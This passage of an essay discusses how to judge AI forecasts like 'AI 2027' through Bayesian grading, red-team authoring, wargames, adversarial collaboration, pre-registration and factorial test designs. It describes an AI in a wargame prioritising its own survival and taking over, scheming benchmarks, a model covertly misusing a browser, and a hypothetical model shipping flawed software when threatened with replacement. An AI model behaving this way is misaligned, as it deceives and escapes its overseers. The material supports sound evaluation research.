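Grades from November disagree more sharply. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that reality was five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Less than two weeks later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's use in their own work. The scenario's figures were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's, a gap of about seven doublings, or a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four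 months. The February grading had put time horizons almost exactly on schedule, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but it used METR's test tasks, which are much tidier than real research.

Even the 1.04 pace depended on comparing METR's data with a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Compared with the graph the group had published, the pace was 0.66. The group reported both figures and explained the error in the graph.

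Authors who grade their own story face many choices like this, and they know which answer would flatter them. The AI Futures Project often chose the less flattering one. Combining the February predictions individually would have given an average of 75% or a median of 84%, but the group used 65% as its headline figure because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. It also published its spreadsheet, and when the story described something that was already true in April 2025, it admitted that "this was an easy one".

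Other decisions are more debatable. In the story, AI in ordinary use no longer caused incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 by late 2025. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group listed this as a potential counterexample but left it undecided, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoked. In August the group named its forecast of public attention to AI as its biggest error, then wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure than the survey it had used. It may be right about the survey, but forecasters seldom look for a better measure after a correct forecast, and if they question only their misses, they will inflate their grades.

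### What a correct prediction is worth

Suppose an event has an 80% chance under one view of AI's future and a 70% chance under a rival view. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, so a reader who gave the first view a 10% chance against its rival should raise that to 11.3%. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, which is enough to offset the evidence from about three correct forecasts of this kind.

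| Chance on the author's view | Chance on the rival view | Ratio after a hit | Ratio after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 5% | 6.00 | 0.74 |

A bold prediction can strongly support a forecaster if it comes true and counts only slightly against them if it fails, while a safe one can hardly help them. The tracker counts hits, so it gives bold and safe predictions equal weight. A forecaster who made ten predictions at 80% and got eight right would be perfectly calibrated, but their combined likelihood ratio against a rival who said 70% each time would be only 1.14⁸ × 0.67², or about 1.3.

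Even that calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned computing power, and a single cause, such as continued investment in data centres, could make all seven come true. If the seven hits were independent, each contributing a factor of 1.14, they would multiply to about 2.5. If all seven follow automatically from continued investment, and the two views differ only over whether investment continues, the hits contribute a combined factor of 1.14.

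Recht thinks the common cause is the companies' own plans. In his view, the predictions in *AI 2027* came from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, which makes them "design documents, not forecasts". Companies often miss their targets, so predicting that they will succeed is still a forecast. But a forecaster with a rival view who reads the same speeches will also expect large data centres and high revenue, so correct predictions about these will not favour either view.

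A survey suggests that high benchmark scores are only weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do everyone's job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They forecast benchmark scores well. For example, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Those who expected such AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than the rest, but their overall accuracy was about the same. Some people with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that it will lead to AI that can do everyone's job.

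The record of *AI 2027* is more impressive when compared with the forecasts of people who thought AI would stall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Most had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, were among the furthest off. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it did rather well compared with these groups. Todd's method is also better than grading one scenario alone, because it shows what other forecasters predicted.

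METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic may be the most informative result so far. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up AI research much would have given it a low probability, so it belongs near the bottom row of the table. But its weight depends on how reliable it is. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and readers can't see the redacted evidence behind the estimate.

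### Why early hits say little about the ending

The two endings of *AI 2027*, one in extinction and one in survival, share every event until the leading company decides what to do about a model it can't trust. A correct prediction about an event before that decision is equally likely under both endings, so its likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

The hits can still make extinction more likely overall, by making rapid progress more likely. Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that AI advances as fast as in the story, a 40% chance that it is then misaligned, and a 50% chance that nobody then stops it:

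**0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%**

If a perfect record on benchmarks and revenue convinced her completely about the speed, her total would rise to 20%, the highest that this kind of evidence could take it. Her 40% and 50% are already conditional on fast progress, so they should already reflect having less time to find a fault or agree on a treaty.

In 2008 the researcher Graham Turner compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with 30 years of data. He found a fairly close match with the book's standard run, in which society collapses during the twenty-first century. This was a success for World3, the model behind the scenarios. But the collapse comes later in the run than the years Turner checked, so the match was much better evidence about growth than about collapse.

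The step from fast AI research to superintelligence needs separate support. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely confirms METR's findings about Anthropic but denies that they support the group's new forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI could automate AI research, but they think progress will then slow because companies lack data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028, and that range depends heavily on the step from fast research to superintelligence, which no grading of forecasts has tested.

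The forecasts have also been weakest on the subjects that matter most to the ending. Kokotajlo's main error in 2021 was about persuasion, and the clearest misses in August 2026 were about the Chinese government and public opinion. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey made a similar mistake when they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.6%. They also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, by nearly half, but revenue doesn't decide whether a government or a company's board shuts down a dangerous model.

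Some early events could indicate which ending is more likely. For example, if a leading company found strong evidence that its best model was working against it and kept using the model anyway, that would be much more likely in a world heading for the "race" ending than in one where companies respond to warnings. Correctly predicting such an event would be stronger evidence about the ending than correctly predicting any number of benchmark scores.

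## Letting opponents write or play the scenario

Hundreds of people reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page thanks Marcus and Ngo among them, but the authors decided which objections to act on. After publication, a reader called Wei Dai asked why, in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory without resisting, when it would know that the company had caught it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' published replies to critics, Kokotajlo calls this a good objection and says he had already thought of it and decided not to change the story.

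In *red-team authoring*, people who want the argument to fail write the scenario or play its characters, which takes some of these decisions away from the author.

### How red-team authoring works

Suppose a company claims that its auditors will stop any hidden flaw in its grid software before the flaw causes a blackout. A grid operator could test that claim in five steps:

1. **The company commits to its defences.** It lists the auditors' tests, the alarms and the powers of the control-room staff. It can't invent another safeguard after seeing the attack.
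2. **An opponent writes the attack.** The operator hires a security team and pays it a bonus if the attack ends in a blackout. The team sees the full test plan, because a model that writes the software might see it too.
3. **The defenders write their own response.** Auditors and control-room staff write down what they would do at each stage, knowing only what they would know at the time. They might learn that a line is overheating, but not that a model hid a flaw.
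4. **Outside judges settle disputes.** If the two sides disagree about whether staff could disconnect six lines in ten minutes, engineers from another grid decide and give their reasons. Where they are unsure, they can agree on a probability and roll dice.
5. **The operator publishes every attempt.** For a failed attack, it reports which step stopped the team and how long the team had worked, since a failure means little if nobody tried hard.

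In the original story, the author chose the flaw, the auditors' mistake and the blackout. In this version, the attackers choose the flaw but not how the auditors respond, and neither side can write the ending alone. The operator still picks the question, the teams and the judges.

A poor choice of judges can waste most of the effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds with probability 0.7 if auditors usually miss hidden flaws and 0.2 if they usually catch them. A successful attack then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises a 10% estimate to 28%. Now suppose that the judges decide half of all cases by which side writes better, so that the attackers win half of those whatever the auditors are like:

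**(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60 / 0.35 ≈ 1.7**

The same success now raises the estimate only to 16%.

Four existing practices each do part of this job.

| Practice | Who supplies the opposition | Who decides what happens | What the organiser still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise or wargame | Players with conflicting aims | A facilitator, using rules and sometimes dice | The starting point, roles and rules |
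| Counter-scenario | A critic who writes a rival story | The critic | Whether to answer it or award it a prize |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who hold the opposite view | Both sides, who look for evidence that would change their minds | Who takes part and what they discuss |
| Assigned dissent | A colleague whose job is to object | The group that hears the objections | Who dissents and whether anything changes |

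### Players with their own aims

In a tabletop exercise, players play governments, companies or other actors and announce their actions, and a facilitator describes the consequences. The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Its standard version starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* timeline, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it thinks its story is no longer close to a robust prediction after that point.

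In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one session. A member of the *AI 2027* team ran it, and AI improved at the pace set out in that scenario, with each 30-minute round covering a few months. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire field of AI safety. A dice roll determined the AI's values, and Adler's AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

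The players therefore controlled what governments and companies did, but not how fast AI advanced. Most sessions end with superintelligence, which isn't surprising at that pace. The variety of endings is more informative. Sometimes governments leave everything to the leading company, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have reached a third world war. This shows that the two published endings are far from the only ones that fit the same beginning. It doesn't show how common misaligned AI would be, because dice determine that in the game.

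The AI Futures Project values separate players because each pursues the goals of one role, which makes the story more likely to include moves that real actors would have reasons to make. A lone author has to keep every actor's reasons in mind at once.

Adler pointed out that his own plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would come up with. His victories are therefore stronger evidence than his defeats. If a person playing a superintelligence for an afternoon can take over the world in the game, a real one could probably do so too, provided the other players defended themselves about as well as real governments would. A defeat shows only that the defences held against a weaker attack than a superintelligence would probably make.

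Some exercises give players less control. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants play senior officials who advise the American government on a crisis that RAND has written. Their discussion can expose a bad response plan, but not a reason why the crisis would never happen.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising showed

Intelligence Rising is an older game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI technologies, without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Teams can keep moves secret, and they have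 budgets and scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

Secret moves often surprised players. Those who had done well for most of a game frequently discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2024 preprint also reports that several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, that companies emphasised safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and that the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

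But some of the patterns came partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Players could have prevented this, so the result is some evidence about real governments, but weaker than it first appears. The three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis relies on memory.

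The players had a lot in common too. In 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Eight games were played entirely online. Of the rest, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. The preprint reports that China in the games was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk, which may reflect how mostly Western players imagine China. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

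Shared assumptions reduce how much 43 games can add to one. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two games, then:

**effective number of games = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

With 43 games and a correlation of even 0.2, the effective number of independent games is 43 / 9.4, or about 4.6. Another 43 games with the same kinds of players and the same facilitators would raise it only to about 4.8. We would probably learn more from a few games run by a different team in Beijing, and the facilitators call for other teams to design and run such games elsewhere.

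Players also have less to lose than the people they portray. Pausing AI development often prevented catastrophe in Intelligence Rising, but the facilitators concede that such caution may be unrealistic. Players lose only a few points by pausing, so they may do it more readily than a chief executive who could lose the company.

When realistic opponents are scarce, an AI could play them. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame from November 2025 in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-powered adversary in an invented Arctic crisis. The institute wanted to test whether an off-the-shelf system could credibly imitate a state. An AI has no career to protect and no colleagues in the room, but the institute gave it extra prompts and measures of national priorities, and so still controlled some of its behaviour through instructions instead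 of a script.

### What wargames can show

Research on wargaming supports using games to explore decisions more than to estimate probabilities. A 2020 review by Bartels, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, identifies four purposes for policy games: learning how experts think a problem works, comparing decisions under different conditions, finding new options, and judging players' decisions against a standard. Estimating how often a war or a takeover would happen is not among them. Peter Perla, whose 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming* is a standard introduction, warned that nobody can repeat a wargame exactly because it depends on the people playing.

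Games are better at producing ideas, because another player can suggest some of the things a person would never think of alone. Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

There is also evidence that role-playing can predict real decisions. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, had students act out disguised versions of real conflicts, such as labour disputes and takeover battles. In his 2005 results, the students reached the real outcome about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as game theorists or people who guessed. This is a good reason to use players instead of a lone author to forecast how a president and a chief executive would bargain. It offers much less support for a player's idea of what a superintelligence would do, because Green's students were playing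 other humans.

### Rival stories and prizes

A critic can also write a complete alternative scenario. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for persuading it to change an important forecast enough that it would have written the story substantially differently. The prize for an alternative is generous for a blog post but small for serious research. Someone who spent 100 hours on a scenario would earn $25 an hour, and only if the project judged it good enough.

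The project is therefore judging criticism of its own work. It named three earlier stories that would have qualified, including "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years", whose title suggests little disagreement about the pace. Not all of the later stories inspired by *AI 2027* come from opponents either. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 6,000-word scenario from January 2026, came out of a training programme in which its writers worked with the AI Futures Project.

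An early reply by a writer called Yitzi was more of a challenge. In "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the rapid acceleration of AI research into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that this could happen. They had left such shocks out because each was less likely than not, but they agreed that at least one of them probably would occur. With their illustrative figure of 30% for each, and assuming independence, the probabilities are:

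| Number of shocks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None, as in *AI 2027* | 34% |
| One | 44% |
| Two | 19% |
| All three, as in Yitzi's story | 3% |

Neither story contains the most likely number of shocks, but reading both makes it easier to see that *AI 2027* assumes unusually calm conditions, even for a reader who finds Yitzi's version far-fetched.

Counter-scenarios are most useful where an author has left something out on purpose. The Centre for Future Generations based its scenarios on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It left out a world in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought that world unlikely. Outside experts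 reviewed the scenarios, but a company that publishes open models would have had a much stronger reason to write the missing one.

### Does a critic owe a full alternative?

Kokotajlo has asked some critics to write their own scenarios, and AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether this is fair. Supporters think debates about AI's future contain too little concrete detail, and that someone who has done most of the work may reasonably ask others to contribute. Opponents reply that a useful criticism doesn't require a prediction about the whole world, and that demanding one may drive critics away. Nobody has measured whether such requests produce more scenarios or less criticism.

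A critic who disputes a single step of a scenario doesn't need to write an alternative one. Wei Dai raised a serious doubt about the slowdown ending in a few sentences, and a 20,000-word story about another future would not have strengthened it. But a critic who calls the whole forecast wrong should give some account of what would happen instead. Someone who says that governments will stop the race, for instance, should be able to say which government would act and what it would do. A page is often enough, and the AI Futures Project itself says a one-page scenario is better than none.

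Critics can also express disagreement by betting instead of writing a story. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like". He will pay $800 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right, so he can expect to profit only if he thinks his chance of being wrong is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. The two sides agreed on a pool of outside judges, including Tetlock and Zvi, which is an advantage over the $2,500 prize. However, a bet shows only how confident a critic is and doesn't explain the reasons for the disagreement.

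### Opponents who look for a test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opposing scientists jointly design tests that could settle their dispute (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The best-known attempt at one on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). The worried group were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

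For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the danger.

Opinions barely moved. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed even these changes to something other than the arguments they had heard. The worried group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Moving the sceptics from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, far more than any single scenario can provide.

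Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI would often develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

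One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even answering that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A well-controlled test might therefore persuade them, though another long story about a takeover would probably do little.

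Some readers thought the study reflected badly on the worried group. One argued that a long argument that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This is a reasonable point, but superforecasters were later among those who most underestimated AI progress, so their record on other subjects may not carry over to AI. Another reader noted that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely more on theory than someone who expects past trends to continue.

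The small shift matches an earlier and larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. Scientists in other fields are somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Few had abandoned their original theory.

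In the power-grid dispute, the company and its critic would only need to agree that planting 100 flaws would be a fair test, even if they still disagreed about everything else.

### Devil's advocates and premortems

An organisation that can't find a real opponent can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the group's preferred plan regardless of their own opinion of it. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used this method made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments also found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice.

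Sincere opponents seem to work better than people assigned to disagree. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced a devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A developer that asks an employee to play devil's advocate against its safety case could therefore become more confident in it without having found any flaws.

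In a *premortem*, every member of a team raises objections to its plan. The leader tells them to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure before anyone speaks, and the team then compares lists. Employees who would hesitate to call the plan bad can more easily explain a failure they have been told to assume.

The idea draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington on *prospective hindsight*, their term for explaining a future event as though it had already happened. They varied whether people thought of an event as past or future, and whether its outcome was certain or only possible. People gave fuller explanations, with more concrete events, when the outcome was certain. Placing the event in the past had little effect by itself.

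Mitchell and colleagues examined the explanations people gave, but did not test whether the explanations were correct or led to better plans. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised premortems, wrote in 2007 that this research showed a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes, but the experiment did not measure this. If a team lists 13 possible causes of a blackout instead of ten, the extra three could include the correct one, or they could all be wrong.

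Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins later tested premortems more directly, in a 2010 study that asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the study could not show that it was more accurate. Treating an event as certain also tends to make it seem more likely. A premortem is therefore a good way to find hazards for a safety case, but a poor way to estimate how likely they are.

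### Opponents also choose what to publish

Giving the scenario to an opponent can replace one bias with another. A rival software company has good reasons to find a way to cause a blackout and no reason to mention the 40 attacks that failed. Whoever hires the opponents can also be selective. Suppose three independent teams each have a 60% chance of finding a way to cause a blackout. If the software company hires all three but publishes only a failed attack, there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that it will have one to publish. If a critic hires the same teams and publishes only a success, the chance is 94% (1 − 0.4³).

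The opponents in both cases could be sincere, but the AI Futures Project chose and paid Ngo, and Anthropic chose METR. So even when a reviewer is free to publish, readers should ask whether anyone else did the same work and what happened to the results.

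## Fixing scenarios, measures and probabilities in advance

A company that hires three teams to attack its auditing and publishes only the attack that failed would find this harder to get away with if it had announced all three attempts beforehand. *Pre-registration* means publicly fixing the scenarios, measures and pass criteria before anyone knows the results. For the power-grid software, a registered plan would state five things:

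1. **The situations the test represents**, such as every job in which a model edits software that protects power lines.
2. **The rule for choosing cases**, such as 50 jobs picked by a random number generator.
3. **What counts as a failure**, such as flawed software going into service.
4. **The pass mark**, such as no more than one failure in the 50 cases.
5. **What the company will publish if the software fails**, such as every transcript within a month.

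With this plan registered, a company that saw three failures could not decide afterwards that two of them didn't count. Readers would also know the number of attempts, which they need to weigh any one attempt. But the company still writes the plan, and it could register 50 easy cases. Registration only lets other people see that choice and object to it before the results come in.

### What pre-registration changed in other sciences

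*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had.

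In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a registered main outcome, they might have presented those trials as successes. There were other changes around 2000, including a fall in approvals of new heart drugs, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Results from psychology are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples but reported positive results about as often. In economics, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found that registrations often lacked an analysis plan or enough detail to restrict what researchers did later. An earlier version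 by Brodeur and Cook reported that registration alone made no meaningful difference to signs of *p-hacking* (adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant). Studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less of it.

In a stricter format, the *registered report*, outside reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. Van den Akker and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of registered reports in psychology had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than ordinary papers and just as novel.

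A developer therefore achieves very little by registering only the sentence "we will test the model for sabotage". The plan must be detailed enough for outsiders to notice a departure from it, and it helps if they can criticise it before the test begins.

### AI evaluations with registered plans

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case depended on how much an AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered trial on a closely related question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet.

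The registered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A team free to choose its main outcome after seeing the data could have chosen success in growing cells instead. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues reported this as a secondary result. They also combined all the tasks in an analysis they labelled post hoc, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

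OpenAI has used pre-registration to test forecasts of how a model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and used those rates to forecast how often each would occur in real use.

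For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They reported that the data did not support it. They also reported a large error in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method was better at predicting direction. Across several releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not made entirely in advance, because they included a change to the method after the model's release, but they were frozen before the researchers looked at the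 figures from real use.

Studies often depart from their plans, and a good registration lets readers see where. The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what AI models leave out of medical advice, called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase, but only 245 of the 3,600 responses received one. The analysis also used pilot data that the plan had excluded. Readers can see both departures because the paper sets out the plan beside what was done. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) discloses that earlier exploratory tests had shaped its registered hypotheses, so correct predictions count for less.

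Researchers also need a rule for handling mistakes they find after testing starts. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring programs before collecting data. If the researchers later found a flaw, they would leave the original file unchanged and keep it as the reference for every experiment already run under it. This is a good rule for safety tests because developers are most likely to notice flaws in a criterion when their model has just failed it.

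### Turning one story into eight

A registered plan can still contain only one scenario. Researchers can learn more by listing the conditions that might affect how the scenario ends, varying them systematically and counting the failures. Statisticians call this a *factorial design*.

Suppose a grid operator wants to know when flawed software written by a model would get into service. In every run, the model discovers a serious flaw in its own code the night before an audit. The operator varies three factors, each with two settings:

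- **Pressure:** the model either receives an email saying that the company will replace it if the software fails, or receives no such email.
- **Delay:** the model either can or can't ask for more time.
- **Audit:** the auditors test the software either up to full load or only up to 80%.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The operator also lists details that differ from one real job to another, such as the kind of flaw, the season and the size of the region. A random number generator picks 50 combinations of these details, and the operator runs all 50 in every version, for 400 runs altogether. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

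| Threat of replacement | Can ask for a delay | Audit tests up to | Flawed software enters service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Full load | 1 in 50 (2%) |
| No | Yes | 80% | 2 in 50 (4%) |
| No | No | Full load | 2 in 50 (4%) |
| No | No | 80% | 4 in 50 (8%) |
| Yes | Yes | Full load | 2 in 50 (4%) |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 4 in 50 (8%) |
| Yes | No | Full load | 10 in 50 (20%) |
| Yes | No | 80% | 30 in 50 (60%) |

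A critic could write a frightening and realistic story from the bottom row, and the company could write a reassuring one from the top row. Neither story would show that the threat of replacement raises failures from 9 in 200 to 46 in 200, with almost all of the increase occurring when the model can't ask for a delay. In that case failures rise from 6 in 100 to 40 in 100, compared with a rise from 3 in 100 to 6 in 100 when it can ask.

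Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on another, as it does here. Someone who read only the blackout story would probably blame the threatening email or the model. Based on the table, letting the model ask for more time may be an easy remedy.

The design also needs fewer runs, because all 400 help to estimate the effect of each factor. Changing one factor at a time from a common starting point, with 200 runs per condition, would take 800 runs and would not measure the interaction.

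The overall failure rate is 55 in 400, or about 14%, but that describes a world in which all eight versions are equally common. Suppose 95% of real jobs resemble the second row and 5% resemble the last. The rate would then be:

**0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.8%**

The operator would have to get those proportions from records of real work. Williams and colleagues didn't have to estimate them because they drew their cases from real conversations, where common situations turn up more often.

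Ten two-level factors would give 1,024 versions, too many to run 50 times each on a small budget. Researchers could still draw a random sample and report the share in which the model failed, as long as they kept the versions in which nothing went wrong. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, generated scenarios covering 28 kinds of software tools and varied the model's long-term goal, the pressure on it, the hints it received and how closely it was monitored. They kept only the 400 scenarios in which at least one of four models schemed. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it can't show how often models scheme in unfiltered scenarios.

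The filter may also distort comparisons between conditions. Ruan and colleagues applied it with a long-term goal and a light hint switched on. Some scenarios probably passed because a model happened to scheme on that one attempt, and those would tend to show less scheming when run again, whatever the researchers changed. Removing the goal could therefore seem to reduce scheming more than it does.

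### Attaching probabilities to the steps

Some steps in a scenario are impractical to test, such as launching 100 real ransomware attacks to measure how much AI helps. Researchers can instead ask specialists for probabilities under a fixed procedure, a method called *expert elicitation*. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes its main principles as repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between the experts. Nuclear safety regulators already use this kind of structured elicitation.

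SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried a version of the method on cyberattacks. In a pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, described a criminal group that sends targeted emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. They divided the scenario into six parts, which combine as follows:

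**expected yearly damage = number of groups × attempts per group × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of three steps. The pilot covered only one of them, making and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. The experts then estimated the chance if the group had an AI that could solve a particular security puzzle but nothing harder. The fastest human teams had solved the five puzzles used in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it.

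For the easiest puzzle, the final estimates ran from 25.5% to 30%. For the hardest, the five experts gave 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The average is 58%, far from any of their estimates. The three high figures came from one group, which thought that an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The two low ones came from the other group, which thought that making real malware is much messier than solving an isolated puzzle.

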